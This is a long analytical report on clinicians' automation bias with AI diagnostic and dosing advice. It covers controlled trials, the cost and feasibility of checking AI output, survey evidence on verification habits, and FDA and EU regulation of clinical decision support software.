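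The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task, typing in up to three diagnoses for each photograph, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. Without the AI, they listed the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, and its help raised their accuracy to about 33%. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw only the AI's prediction and by 17.7 when they saw a written explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, no form of explanation changed their accuracy by more than about two points.

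The researchers took this as a sign that physicians are resilient. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu as explaining that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and test the AI's explanation against their training, while laypeople use the same explanation to form an opinion. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians is consistent with this account. Xu and colleagues classed a higher share of students than physicians as deferential, with a difference of 6.7 percentage points and a margin of error from 0.4 to 13 points.

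But the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it had very little room to fall. Each physician saw two or three photographs on which the AI was wrong. At their usual accuracy, a group of 38 physicians (about the number who got each form of explanation) would have had about 11 correct answers in total that the AI could have led them to change. Laypeople, who chose between two answers and were 70% accurate, had far more. Accuracy would also stay the same if a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's specific mistakes would be a better test of resilience.

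The measure of deference has a related weakness. Xu and colleagues called people deferential if they were wrong on every photograph that the AI got wrong. About three in four physicians with 11.5% accuracy would fit that description even if they ignored the AI completely. It is therefore unsurprising that deferential physicians had done worse before they got any help.

Physicians may even have resisted the AI too much. Fok and Weld prefer to judge appropriate reliance by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person on the case, not by whether its answer turned out to be right, which nobody can know in advance. By that standard, a physician who is right 11.5% of the time should usually follow an AI that is right 79% of the time. The physicians did include the right diagnosis among their three answers about 60% of the time, but they often didn't put it first.

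Among physicians who got written explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the AI's prediction came first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary by the lead author's department, calls this the weak point in the protection that expertise gives. But each combination of order and explanation had only about 19 physicians, so 19 points is three or four people. Chance might explain the difference, though the low starting accuracy cannot, because it affects both orders equally. After both rounds of decisions, accuracy was about the same in the two orders. Still, the result is a reason to test whether doctors should decide before they see the advice.

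Another limit is that the explanations and the predictions came from different models. Image classifiers made the predictions, and GPT-4V then argued for whatever the classifier had predicted. Its text could not report the classifier's reasons, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to explanations written to defend a given answer. If one model had worked out both the diagnosis and the reasons, weak reasoning might have revealed some errors. However, GopherCite also wrote its answer before choosing its evidence, so this kind of justification also occurs outside the experiment.

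One result suggests that explanations help physicians judge how likely they are to be right, even if they don't improve accuracy. The correlation between physicians' confidence and whether they were right was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can order another test or ask a colleague, but Fok and Weld's standard, joint accuracy on one decision, doesn't measure that benefit. For laypeople, explanations had the opposite effect when the AI was wrong.

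### Radiologists and three formats

In the dermatology study, the explanation and the prediction came from different models. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 for both. They gave 101 US radiologists, who averaged almost 14 years in medicine, 20 published cases, each with a short history and a CT or MRI scan. One group worked without GPT-4. The other groups saw either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

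| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first item | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.

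Only the step-by-step format clearly helped, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it let radiologists judge whether to follow the model. The last column gives that conclusion limited support. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw the list, but no more often than those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation. They also accepted a right diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was wrong and 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was right. If they had been using the reasoning as a check, they should have accepted the diagnosis less often when the reasoning was wrong.

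Better advice could explain some of the gain. The format changed the model's answers as well as their presentation, so the group with the best results also had the most accurate model. The step-by-step format still had the best results after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, but it no longer did when they included only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. On those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without the model.

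The matched comparison is cleaner, but it leaves out most of the cases where the format could make a difference. Only eight of the 20 cases appear to have qualified, based on the reported percentages. The experiment shows that step-by-step output produced better decisions under these conditions, but not that the radiologists caught more errors by reading it.

Fok and Weld's example of a maze with three exits suggests that doctors should benefit from seeing the alternatives, yet the list performed poorly. Its short justifications may not have been good enough for doctors to compare the five diseases it named. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five feels complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. The figures also rest on few errors, since the model was wrong on four to seven cases depending on the format, and these weren't all the same cases. Some radiologists may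 have made the same mistake without the model's help.

GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so none of the formats produced complementary performance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the same outcome in an earlier randomised trial. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Doctors can lose as much accuracy by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice, and researchers who look only for automation bias will miss the errors that come from rejecting good advice.

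### Trials with planted errors

Experiments that rely on a model's natural mistakes yield few wrong answers to study. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors instead. Between June and August 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary references. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

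One planted error concerned a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as ALS, a different and usually fatal disease. Bihorac recounts that it cited an electrical muscle test result the physicians had never received. A careful reader of the case could have noticed that the antibodies conflicted with this diagnosis and that the test result was missing.

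Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, and those with recommendations that included errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points overall and 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis alone. Half the cases in the second group contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. About 70% of physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

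Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, but some of it may have come from lacking the correct advice that the comparison group received in the three altered cases. A physician who spotted every planted error and worked alone could still have scored lower than that group. A third group with no AI would have separated the harm of bad advice from the absence of good advice. Jabbour and colleagues measured unaided accuracy, so the 11.3-point fall they found is clearer evidence that wrong advice can leave doctors worse off than no advice. The Pakistani trial also can't show whether training helped, because all its physicians had the training.

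Doctors don't seem to treat advice differently when it comes from an AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought an AI or a human specialist had given them. This is reasonable if the two are equally reliable, but they may make different kinds of errors. For example, an AI may cite a test that nobody performed, which a human specialist is unlikely to do.

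Doctors may also fail to correct an AI's mistake after seeing how patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute ran two online experiments with 223 doctors, as Khusainov (2026) reports in the Russian outlet *Medical Insider*. An AI sorted fictional patients into those more and less likely to respond to an unproven drug. The doctors decided whether to prescribe it and then learned whether each patient recovered. Many kept following the AI's classification when the outcomes contradicted it, and in one experiment they failed to notice that the drug did not work.

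These studies used simulated cases and often had small samples. Sánchez rates the evidence that relying on AI harms doctors' performance as a signal from single or imperfect studies, which doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. Still, wrong advice consistently lowered doctors' accuracy in several specialties and countries, and the pictures that Jabbour and colleagues tried as explanations did little to prevent the drop.

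### When expertise protects

The studies' results differ most on whether experienced doctors are safer. Two small radiology experiments grouped readers by experience. In the first, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Sánchez gives their accuracy by level of experience. In the second, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). The table shows how often they correctly rated a scan as unremarkable, first without AI and then when an AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

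| Experience | Mammograms: accuracy with right and wrong advice | Brain scans: rated unremarkable without AI and with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80%, 20% | 63%, 23% |
| Moderate | 81%, 25% | 60%, 47% |
| High | 82%, 46% | 63%, 63% |

Experience helped in both studies, but by very different amounts. On brain scans, false alarms had no overall effect on very experienced readers. On mammograms, the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the advice was wrong. The brain-scan figures come from only 30 readings per experience level and condition, and the mammogram study had no readings without AI, so neither study reliably measures the size of the effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that, in a simulation with 20 radiology residents, a higher training level reduced the odds of being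 misled by about 90%. Its researchers call for larger studies to confirm this.

Other results suggest that experience and AI training do not reliably help clinicians catch errors. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians deliberately harmful advice from a conversational AI and found no clear protection from clinical experience. The Pakistani physicians had training in AI and were still misled. Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists with shorter and longer careers to a similar degree.

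Part of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of knowledge as expertise. A course on AI teaches doctors that language models invent facts, but not how to recognise myasthenia gravis. Fok and Weld note that people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a correct one. An experienced reader who looks at the spot an AI has marked may see a normal branching artery, while a beginner may see a bulge and be persuaded that the AI is right. If this is right, experience should protect doctors when it lets them test the advice against evidence in front of them, but help much less when the evidence is ambiguous or the AI has chosen which parts of it to discuss.

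The kind of error probably matters too. A person who plants an error, or a model told to defend one, can pick something plausible, while some of an image classifier's accidental mistakes look absurd to a specialist. When doctors' unaided accuracy is very low, as in the dermatology task, wrong advice can seem harmless because there are few right answers for it to change. No study has yet given doctors with different amounts of experience the same cases, with both natural and planted errors, and also measured how well they do without AI.

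In the apixaban case, a cardiologist who knows the label's rule can reject the low dose from the patient's figures alone, without relying on the system's paragraph. A junior doctor applying the rule just after reading it for the first time could easily take the words "elderly and light, with borderline kidney function" to mean that the patient meets all three criteria, because the phrase mentions each one.

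## How much time and expertise checking takes

Most readers of the apixaban advice, unlike the cardiologist, have to look up the label's rule. That check has five steps, and the later ones take more time and medical knowledge.

| Step | In the apixaban case | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the claim | Pick out "this patient should take 2.5 mg" from the text around it | Careful reading |
| Open the source | Open the label | Seconds, if the link works |
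| Locate the passage | Find the dosing rule for atrial fibrillation, not the one for hip and knee surgery | Some knowledge of how labels are organised |
| Judge support | Compare the three criteria with the patient's figures | Close reading, and the figures |
| Judge fit to the patient | Look for anything else that changes the dose, such as ketoconazole | Clinical knowledge and the whole chart |

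In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the emergency physician Ashoo (2026) divides checking an AI's answer into three parts. Confirming that a source contains the claimed information is straightforward. Confirming that the model interpreted it correctly is slow, because the reader has to know the study's limits and which patients it excluded. The third part is judging whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient, and Ashoo questions whether anyone has time to do this.

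Clinicians can misjudge whether a source supports an answer even when software has found the source and displayed it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources. The physicians rated whether each source supported the AI's answer, whatever they thought of that answer, and could then change their own. On the questions that three physicians rated, they judged 60.6% of the sources supportive. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

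In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the system's was wrong. After looking at the evidence, physicians gave up their correct answer in 2 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the system's answer, and in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported it. These numbers are small, and persuasion may partly explain the ratings of support, since a physician who has come to believe an answer will find support for it more easily. A source can also really support a wrong answer, as the misprinted dosing card does.

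### How long clinicians take

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) timed physicians as they read two AI answers to a real question from their own specialty and rated which was better on accuracy, verifiability and three other qualities. The median time was 127 seconds. The researchers assigned two-thirds of the physicians to see the answers without citations, so the median is roughly how long a specialist needs to read two answers and form an opinion without opening any sources.

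*Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that evaluating and fact-checking a model's answers took 10 to 30 minutes per review in one dataset and 15 to 60 minutes in another. All but one of the models gave no citations, so these times probably include finding the evidence, and good citations should shorten them.

To judge whether advice fits a patient, a clinician may have to read the patient's record. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports that clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read and absorb a simulated primary care record, ranging from under a minute and a half to 20 minutes. GPT-4 summarised a record in 16 seconds, but a clinician checking the summary for omissions has to go back to the record, which uses up most of the time saved.

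Few clinicians have seven minutes to spare for checking. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 clinicians spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit reviewing the chart before they had AI summaries and 3 minutes 4 seconds afterwards, which was not a significant change. Records and desk work already take up nearly half of an outpatient physician's working day, according to time-and-motion data cited in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026).

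Even so, AI can save time after clinicians have reviewed its output. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies of AI-written notes that included the time for review and editing, and found that AI significantly reduced documentation time. The results varied widely between studies, and their pattern suggests that small studies with disappointing results may be missing. Individual studies show how small the saving can be:

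- *Validating Digital Scribes* describes a test in which 21 clinicians took a median of 186 seconds to summarise with AI help and 202 seconds without it.
- In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 164 emergency clinicians spent about as long editing AI-assisted notes (a median of 19.2 minutes) as ordinary ones (18.4 minutes).
- Breast surgery staff in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* reported that "proofing" the AI's summaries was a new step, and that preparing a chart took about as long as before. Only eight people answered that survey.

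Notes about a visit are also unusually easy to check, because the clinician was in the room. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that reading 248 AI-written notes would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each. A doctor can compare a note with a fresh memory of the visit in that time, but has no such memory to help check a claim about a drug they rarely prescribe.

### Doctors who edit AI answers to patients

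In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third told GPT-4o what to change.

The surgeons took an average of 52.0 seconds to write an answer and 27.9 seconds to edit a draft directly. Most of the saving came from drafts they left unchanged. They changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%) and took an average of 50.2 seconds on each of those, about as long as writing a new answer, so they must have averaged about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged. The drafts averaged about 60 words, which take around 15 seconds to read, so the surgeons usually had only a few seconds left to decide whether the advice was right. Correcting a draft by giving instructions took 85.3 seconds, longer than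 writing the answer.

The surgeons caught some clear mistakes, including a statement in one draft that no needle goes into the eye during surgery and an instruction in another to fast for six hours when two hours would be enough. But they often left text unchanged if it was "not completely wrong". One surgeon, who normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, did not change a draft that recommended one week.

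Other surgeons in the study, who did not know how each answer was produced, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the answers written from scratch. So a quick review of a good draft can produce better advice than a busy doctor writing alone. The study does not show how much the review contributed, because nobody rated the original drafts separately. The surgeons' expertise was also close to a best case, since each did at least ten cataract operations a week.

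### The price of finding a rare error

If 2% of a system's claims are wrong and each check takes two minutes, a perfect checker goes through 50 claims and spends 100 minutes for every error found. For an imperfect checker:

minutes per error found = *t* / (*e* × *d*)

Here *t* is the number of minutes per check, *e* is the share of claims that are wrong, and *d* is the share of wrong claims that the checker catches. In the table, *t* is two minutes. The last column uses a detection rate from a study that Ashoo describes, in which junior clinicians working through simulated cases caught 15.8% of the false statements in GPT-4o's output.

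| Claims that are wrong | Checker catches all errors | Checker catches half | Checker catches 15.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 2% | 100 minutes | 3.3 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 0.5% | 6.7 hours | 13.3 hours | 42 hours |
| 0.1% | 33 hours | 67 hours | 211 hours |

Whenever a developer halves a system's error rate, finding each remaining error takes twice as much work. Patients are still better off with the more accurate system, but checking everything becomes harder to justify.

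The table's figures also hold only if people stay equally alert as errors become rarer, and they probably don't. Psychologists have found that people miss a target more often when it seldom appears, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. They have shown it mainly in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, so its size for written medical advice is uncertain. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors when one claim in ten is wrong, but 50% when one in a hundred is. The checking time per error found then rises sixteenfold, from 25 minutes to 400, although errors are only ten times rarer.

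The same problem appears in real data from OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions with citations to the medical literature. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that it returned for 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found three abstracts with attribution errors, but they did not test whether the references support the claims. At 15 seconds per lookup, a clinician would need almost 21 hours just to confirm that all the references exist. Each answer had about 33 citations, so at two minutes per citation, checking whether they support one answer's claims would take over an hour.

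A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and gets three claims about each would have 60 claims to check. At two minutes per claim, that would take two hours a day. If 2% of the claims were wrong, a doctor who caught every error would find about one a day.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose that one in every 100 uncorrected wrong doses of an anticoagulant leads to a stroke or a serious bleed. At a 2% error rate, preventing one such event means catching 100 errors, which takes a perfect checker about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Many hospitals would probably accept that. At a 0.1% error rate, it takes over 3,300 hours, close to two years of a doctor's work, and the doctor might well do more good by spending that time elsewhere. Even four weeks of checking would be far too much for low-risk text such as a leaflet about parking.

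Clinicians would therefore do best to check the claims that could do the most harm. But in the study that Ashoo describes, the junior clinicians caught no more false statements when the stakes were higher. They were working on simulations, though, and might be more careful with a real patient.

### What clinicians say they do

Gizmodo reports that NBC News asked doctors who use OpenEvidence how often they open its sources, and most said they do so only when a result is unexpected. This finding relies on the doctors' own accounts, but the habit is plausible and saves time. It can catch errors that look strange. In the apixaban case, though, the family doctor has already suggested the low dose, so the hospital doctor would not be surprised by the advice and would have no reason to open the label.

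Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, about a different task, writing clinical documents. They invited 315 staff between January and March 2026 and analysed 126 responses. Of these respondents, 56 used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, at least once a week for documents, mainly referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries. Just over half of them were residents, doctors still in specialist training.

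These regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Thirty-six of the 56 (64.3%) had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if nobody had corrected it. Users who trusted the accuracy of AI text more tended to check less (correlation of −0.31). Users who had come across such an error reported checking 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for those who hadn't.

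This last difference could mean that finding an error makes people more careful, or that careful people find more errors. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show whether trust reduces checking or whether people who check less come to trust the tool.

The 70.3% is also self-reported. Stoiacovici and colleagues warn that people may misremember or give the answer they think a careful professional should give, and nobody observed the checking. The true figure may well be lower. It is unclear what users compared the text with when they checked "line by line". Reading a discharge summary closely can reveal a strange sentence, but finding a missing diagnosis requires the source record. The survey asked only whether people had ever met a serious error, so its 64.3% figure doesn't show how often the tools make one.

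Most users (73.2%) were concerned about factual errors, and their average trust score was only 44 out of 100. They estimated that the tools saved them 26 minutes a day. Many may have decided that full checking was not worth the time.

### Checking outside one's own field

A doctor with unlimited time could still fail to judge a claim, because the last two steps require knowledge. Clinicians often turn to AI when they lack that knowledge. A study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 examined about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence since January 2024. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty. Anupam Jena, who co-wrote the study, names this as one of the study's two main findings in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study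 Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*.

The top figure, for emergency medicine, probably overstates the gap, because emergency physicians treat chest pain every day but a question about it could easily count as cardiology. Still, at least a third of the questions in every specialty came from people working outside it. Early-career physicians used the tool most relative to their numbers. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The study measured use of the tool, not whether its answers were right.

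A third of the physicians' questions were about treatment and about 14% were about diagnosis. The French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) points out that most published tests cover diagnosis and exam questions, so less is known about how reliable the tools are for treatments and doses.

Suppose a system recommends 2.5 mg for the 78-year-old in the apixaban case and cites the Korean study of patients who met one criterion, which found no significant difference between the doses in clots or bleeding. A reader can confirm that finding from the abstract in under a minute. But the finding does not justify the lower dose, and to see why, the reader has to notice how few clots and bleeds there were and know why that matters. It also helps to know that the patients' own doctors had chosen the doses, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A clinician who learned to judge studies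 this way years ago may have forgotten how, or may not have time to do it between patients.

An omission, such as a missing ketoconazole interaction, is even harder for a generalist to notice. Specialists check answers more quickly and safely, but they have less need of them.

Even specialists may disagree about what is easy to check. Feng and colleagues compared physicians who had rated the same pair of answers and found that they agreed on which was more verifiable only slightly more than chance would predict. Their kappa (0% for chance agreement, 100% for perfect agreement) was 9%, compared with 23% to 38% for the other four qualities. This may be partly because most of the physicians had no citations to look at, but the low agreement suggests that a developer cannot establish that an answer is checkable by asking a few experts.

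### Efficient selection or complacency

A user who checks 70% of outputs may be right to do so. An experienced clinician who has learned that a tool writes reliable referral letters but makes mistakes in medication lists can concentrate on the lists and skim the rest. Stoiacovici and colleagues accept that such selective checking could explain their results, and that they cannot distinguish it from complacency using their survey.

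Interviews with 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia offer some support for selective checking. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues found that clinicians valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations, and expected to need them less as they gained experience with a tool. That would be a sensible use of limited attention. But none of these clinicians had used an AI-driven decision-support tool, so the findings reflect their expectations rather than their behaviour. Clinicians who had become complacent might also say that they needed fewer explanations because they knew the tool better.

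Whether a clinician checks enough outputs depends on the errors in the unchecked ones rather than on the percentage checked. The next table shows three hypothetical clinicians who each check 700 of 1,000 outputs. Of the 1,000 outputs, 20 contain an error.

| How the clinician chooses | Errors in the 700 checked | Errors in the 300 unchecked | Error rate in the unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the risky outputs | 18 | 2 | 0.7% |
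| Checks at random | 14 | 6 | 2.0% |
| Skips the outputs that look convincing | 11 | 9 | 3.0% |

All three would report a checking rate of 70% in a survey. To tell them apart, a hospital would need to record which outputs each one checked and have independent reviewers compare every output, or a random sample, with the patient's record. Stoiacovici and colleagues call for such independent review. They also call for studies that follow clinicians from before they adopt a tool and relate their checking to trust, workload and the type of task. Reviewers would also have to weigh errors by their harm, because two unchecked mistakes in anticoagulant doses could matter more than nine in formatting.

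Changes in checking over time would also help distinguish good judgment from complacency. A clinician who judges well when to check should check more when the hospital installs a new version of the tool, a guideline changes or an unfamiliar kind of patient arrives. If checking declines steadily after months without a noticed error, and none of these events reverses the decline, complacency is the more likely explanation.

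## Laws that rely on clinicians' independent review

Hospitals can rarely tell whether their clinicians check AI output selectively or have become complacent, but regulators in the United States and Europe rely on clinicians to check it. In the United States, this expectation helps determine whether the FDA regulates a product.

### Four criteria for staying unregulated

In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The agency's current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance dated 29 January that replaced a version from 6 January. Software qualifies for the exclusion only if it meets all four criteria:

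1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works from medical information, such as a lab result, a discharge summary, a guideline or a drug label.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

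Software that fails a criterion counts as a device. It can still be sold, but the FDA can require clearance or approval first.

The apixaban system recommends a single dose. The FDA counts this as a specific treatment output, so the system does not meet the third criterion. Since January, however, the agency has chosen not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how developers should decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate. The apixaban label gives one dose for this patient, so the system's status would probably depend on the fourth criterion.

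The FDA recommends four kinds of disclosure for meeting that criterion, but developers may take another approach. The last column of the table shows whether each kind would reveal that the family doctor's remark changed the dose.

| Recommended disclosure | For the apixaban system | Reveals the remark's influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and patients | Dosing advice for doctors treating atrial fibrillation | No |
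| The medical information the software needs | The label, the chart and the referral letter | Only that the system reads the letter |
| How the developer built and tested it | A plain-language summary of the method, data and study results | Only if the developer tested for stray remarks |
| Facts about this patient, including missing data | Age, weight and creatinine next to the rule | No, but it shows that the dose is wrong |

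Two hypothetical products in the guidance fail the fourth criterion. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram, but doctors cannot tell which parts of the record it uses, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the result. The other ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, but it does not provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

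Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because the FDA considers a professional unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can therefore avoid enforcement, while one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours remains a device. The 2022 guidance placed this limit under the third criterion, but it now falls under the fourth, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials. The 29 January version of the guidance deleted a leftover reference to the limit.

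The FDA bases its reasoning on automation bias. It distinguishes errors of commission, such as following wrong advice, from errors of omission, such as failing to act because no alert appeared. It expects both to become more likely under time pressure, so it considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. It suggests that some developers may need to do usability testing, but it does not ask them to measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice.

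The guidance mentions AI only in passing, and later documents have not supplied the missing detail. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open which generative tools are devices. The FDA's page for the paper describes it as neither guidance nor a change of policy. The agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). Until then, developers have to work from the January document.

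### What counts as the basis

*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that language models fail the fourth criterion in three ways. First, the true basis of an answer is a series of word probabilities that no clinician can usefully inspect, and a justification written afterwards is only more generated text. Second, citations may be invented or may not support the claim, and a clinician can discover this only by opening them. Third, a single confident recommendation hides the model's uncertainty, so it can satisfy the wording of the guidance but not its purpose.

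The objection about word probabilities depends on reading "basis" as the cause of the output, but the word could also mean the evidence for the output. In MYCIN the two were the same, because the rule shown on the screen had produced the advice. In a language model they can differ. Parts of the FDA's guidance fit each reading. The FDA recommends showing how a patient's data match the criteria in a guideline, which provides evidence. But the mammogram product fails partly because doctors cannot see which variables influenced its suggestions, which concerns the cause.

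If "basis" means evidence, the apixaban output could pass, because a doctor who sees the label's rule beside the patient's three figures has enough information to reject the low dose, even without seeing the remark's influence. If "basis" means cause, the output fails, as would most output from current language models, because no developer can guarantee that a justification reports what influenced the answer.

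The evidence reading seems closer to the criterion's purpose. Congress wanted clinicians to use their own judgement, and good evidence lets them do so regardless of how the software reached its suggestion. This works less well when the evidence doesn't settle the decision, as with the patient with the falls and the bleeding ulcer.

Even under the evidence reading, fluent prose with citations is not enough. The depression product fails even though it draws on real studies. The FDA also recommends putting the most relevant information first and avoiding information overload, so a developer who only links to the full apixaban label would have a weak case.

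### Intended purpose and actual use

The exemption depends on the software's intended purpose, not on how clinicians actually use it, so a developer that provides every recommended disclosure can keep the exemption even if most users open a source only when an answer surprises them. The FDA does consider likely behaviour when a decision is urgent, but it has not defined "time-critical", as Covington notes. Clinicians can also be short of time when a decision isn't urgent. An apixaban dose can usually wait an hour, but the doctor may have only two minutes to spend on it. In its examples of software that qualifies, the FDA stipulates that the user is expected to have enough time and training.

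Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, describe the same problem in European device law. A formalist test is based on the manufacturer's declared purpose for the software. This test is predictable, but a manufacturer may escape regulation with a disclaimer that its software is merely advisory. A functional test is also based on the software's actual capacity to influence decisions. Khan and Saeed prefer the functional test, but only for software that uses an individual patient's data and has a reasonably foreseeable influence on clinicians.

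Their test would catch tools whose users rarely check them. It would also make the law harder to follow, because a developer might have to study its users before knowing whether its tool needed approval. The answer could also differ between a busy hospital and a quiet one.

### The case for the American rule

The exemption keeps useful reference tools available. The FDA's examples include drug interaction alerts, screening reminders, and software that matches a patient's diagnosis to treatment guidelines. Requiring approval for each could delay tools that prevent errors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) similarly warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The concern is real, although the Chamber represents companies that would bear the cost of regulation.

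The FDA's stricter reading in 2022 shows that a rule meant to protect judgement can work badly. It seemed to require a list of options even when only one was appropriate, and critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that such conditions went beyond the statute. A list is also not clearly safer, because in the experiment with radiologists, those who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses adopted its mistakes more often than those who saw a single diagnosis.

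The rule also makes clear who decides and gives developers a reason to show their sources. The US health secretary can bring an exempt function back under device regulation, after notice and a comment period, by finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. These are good reasons to exempt software whose advice a clinician can quickly check, but they are weaker for a tool that writes 33 citations per answer, because the clinician is then responsible for a check that no clinician has time to do.

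### The European Union's AI Act

European law exempts less software than US law does. Khan and Saeed explain that software that informs diagnosis or treatment is a class IIa medical device by default, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that software can be a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. The FDA does not regulate similar interaction alerts.

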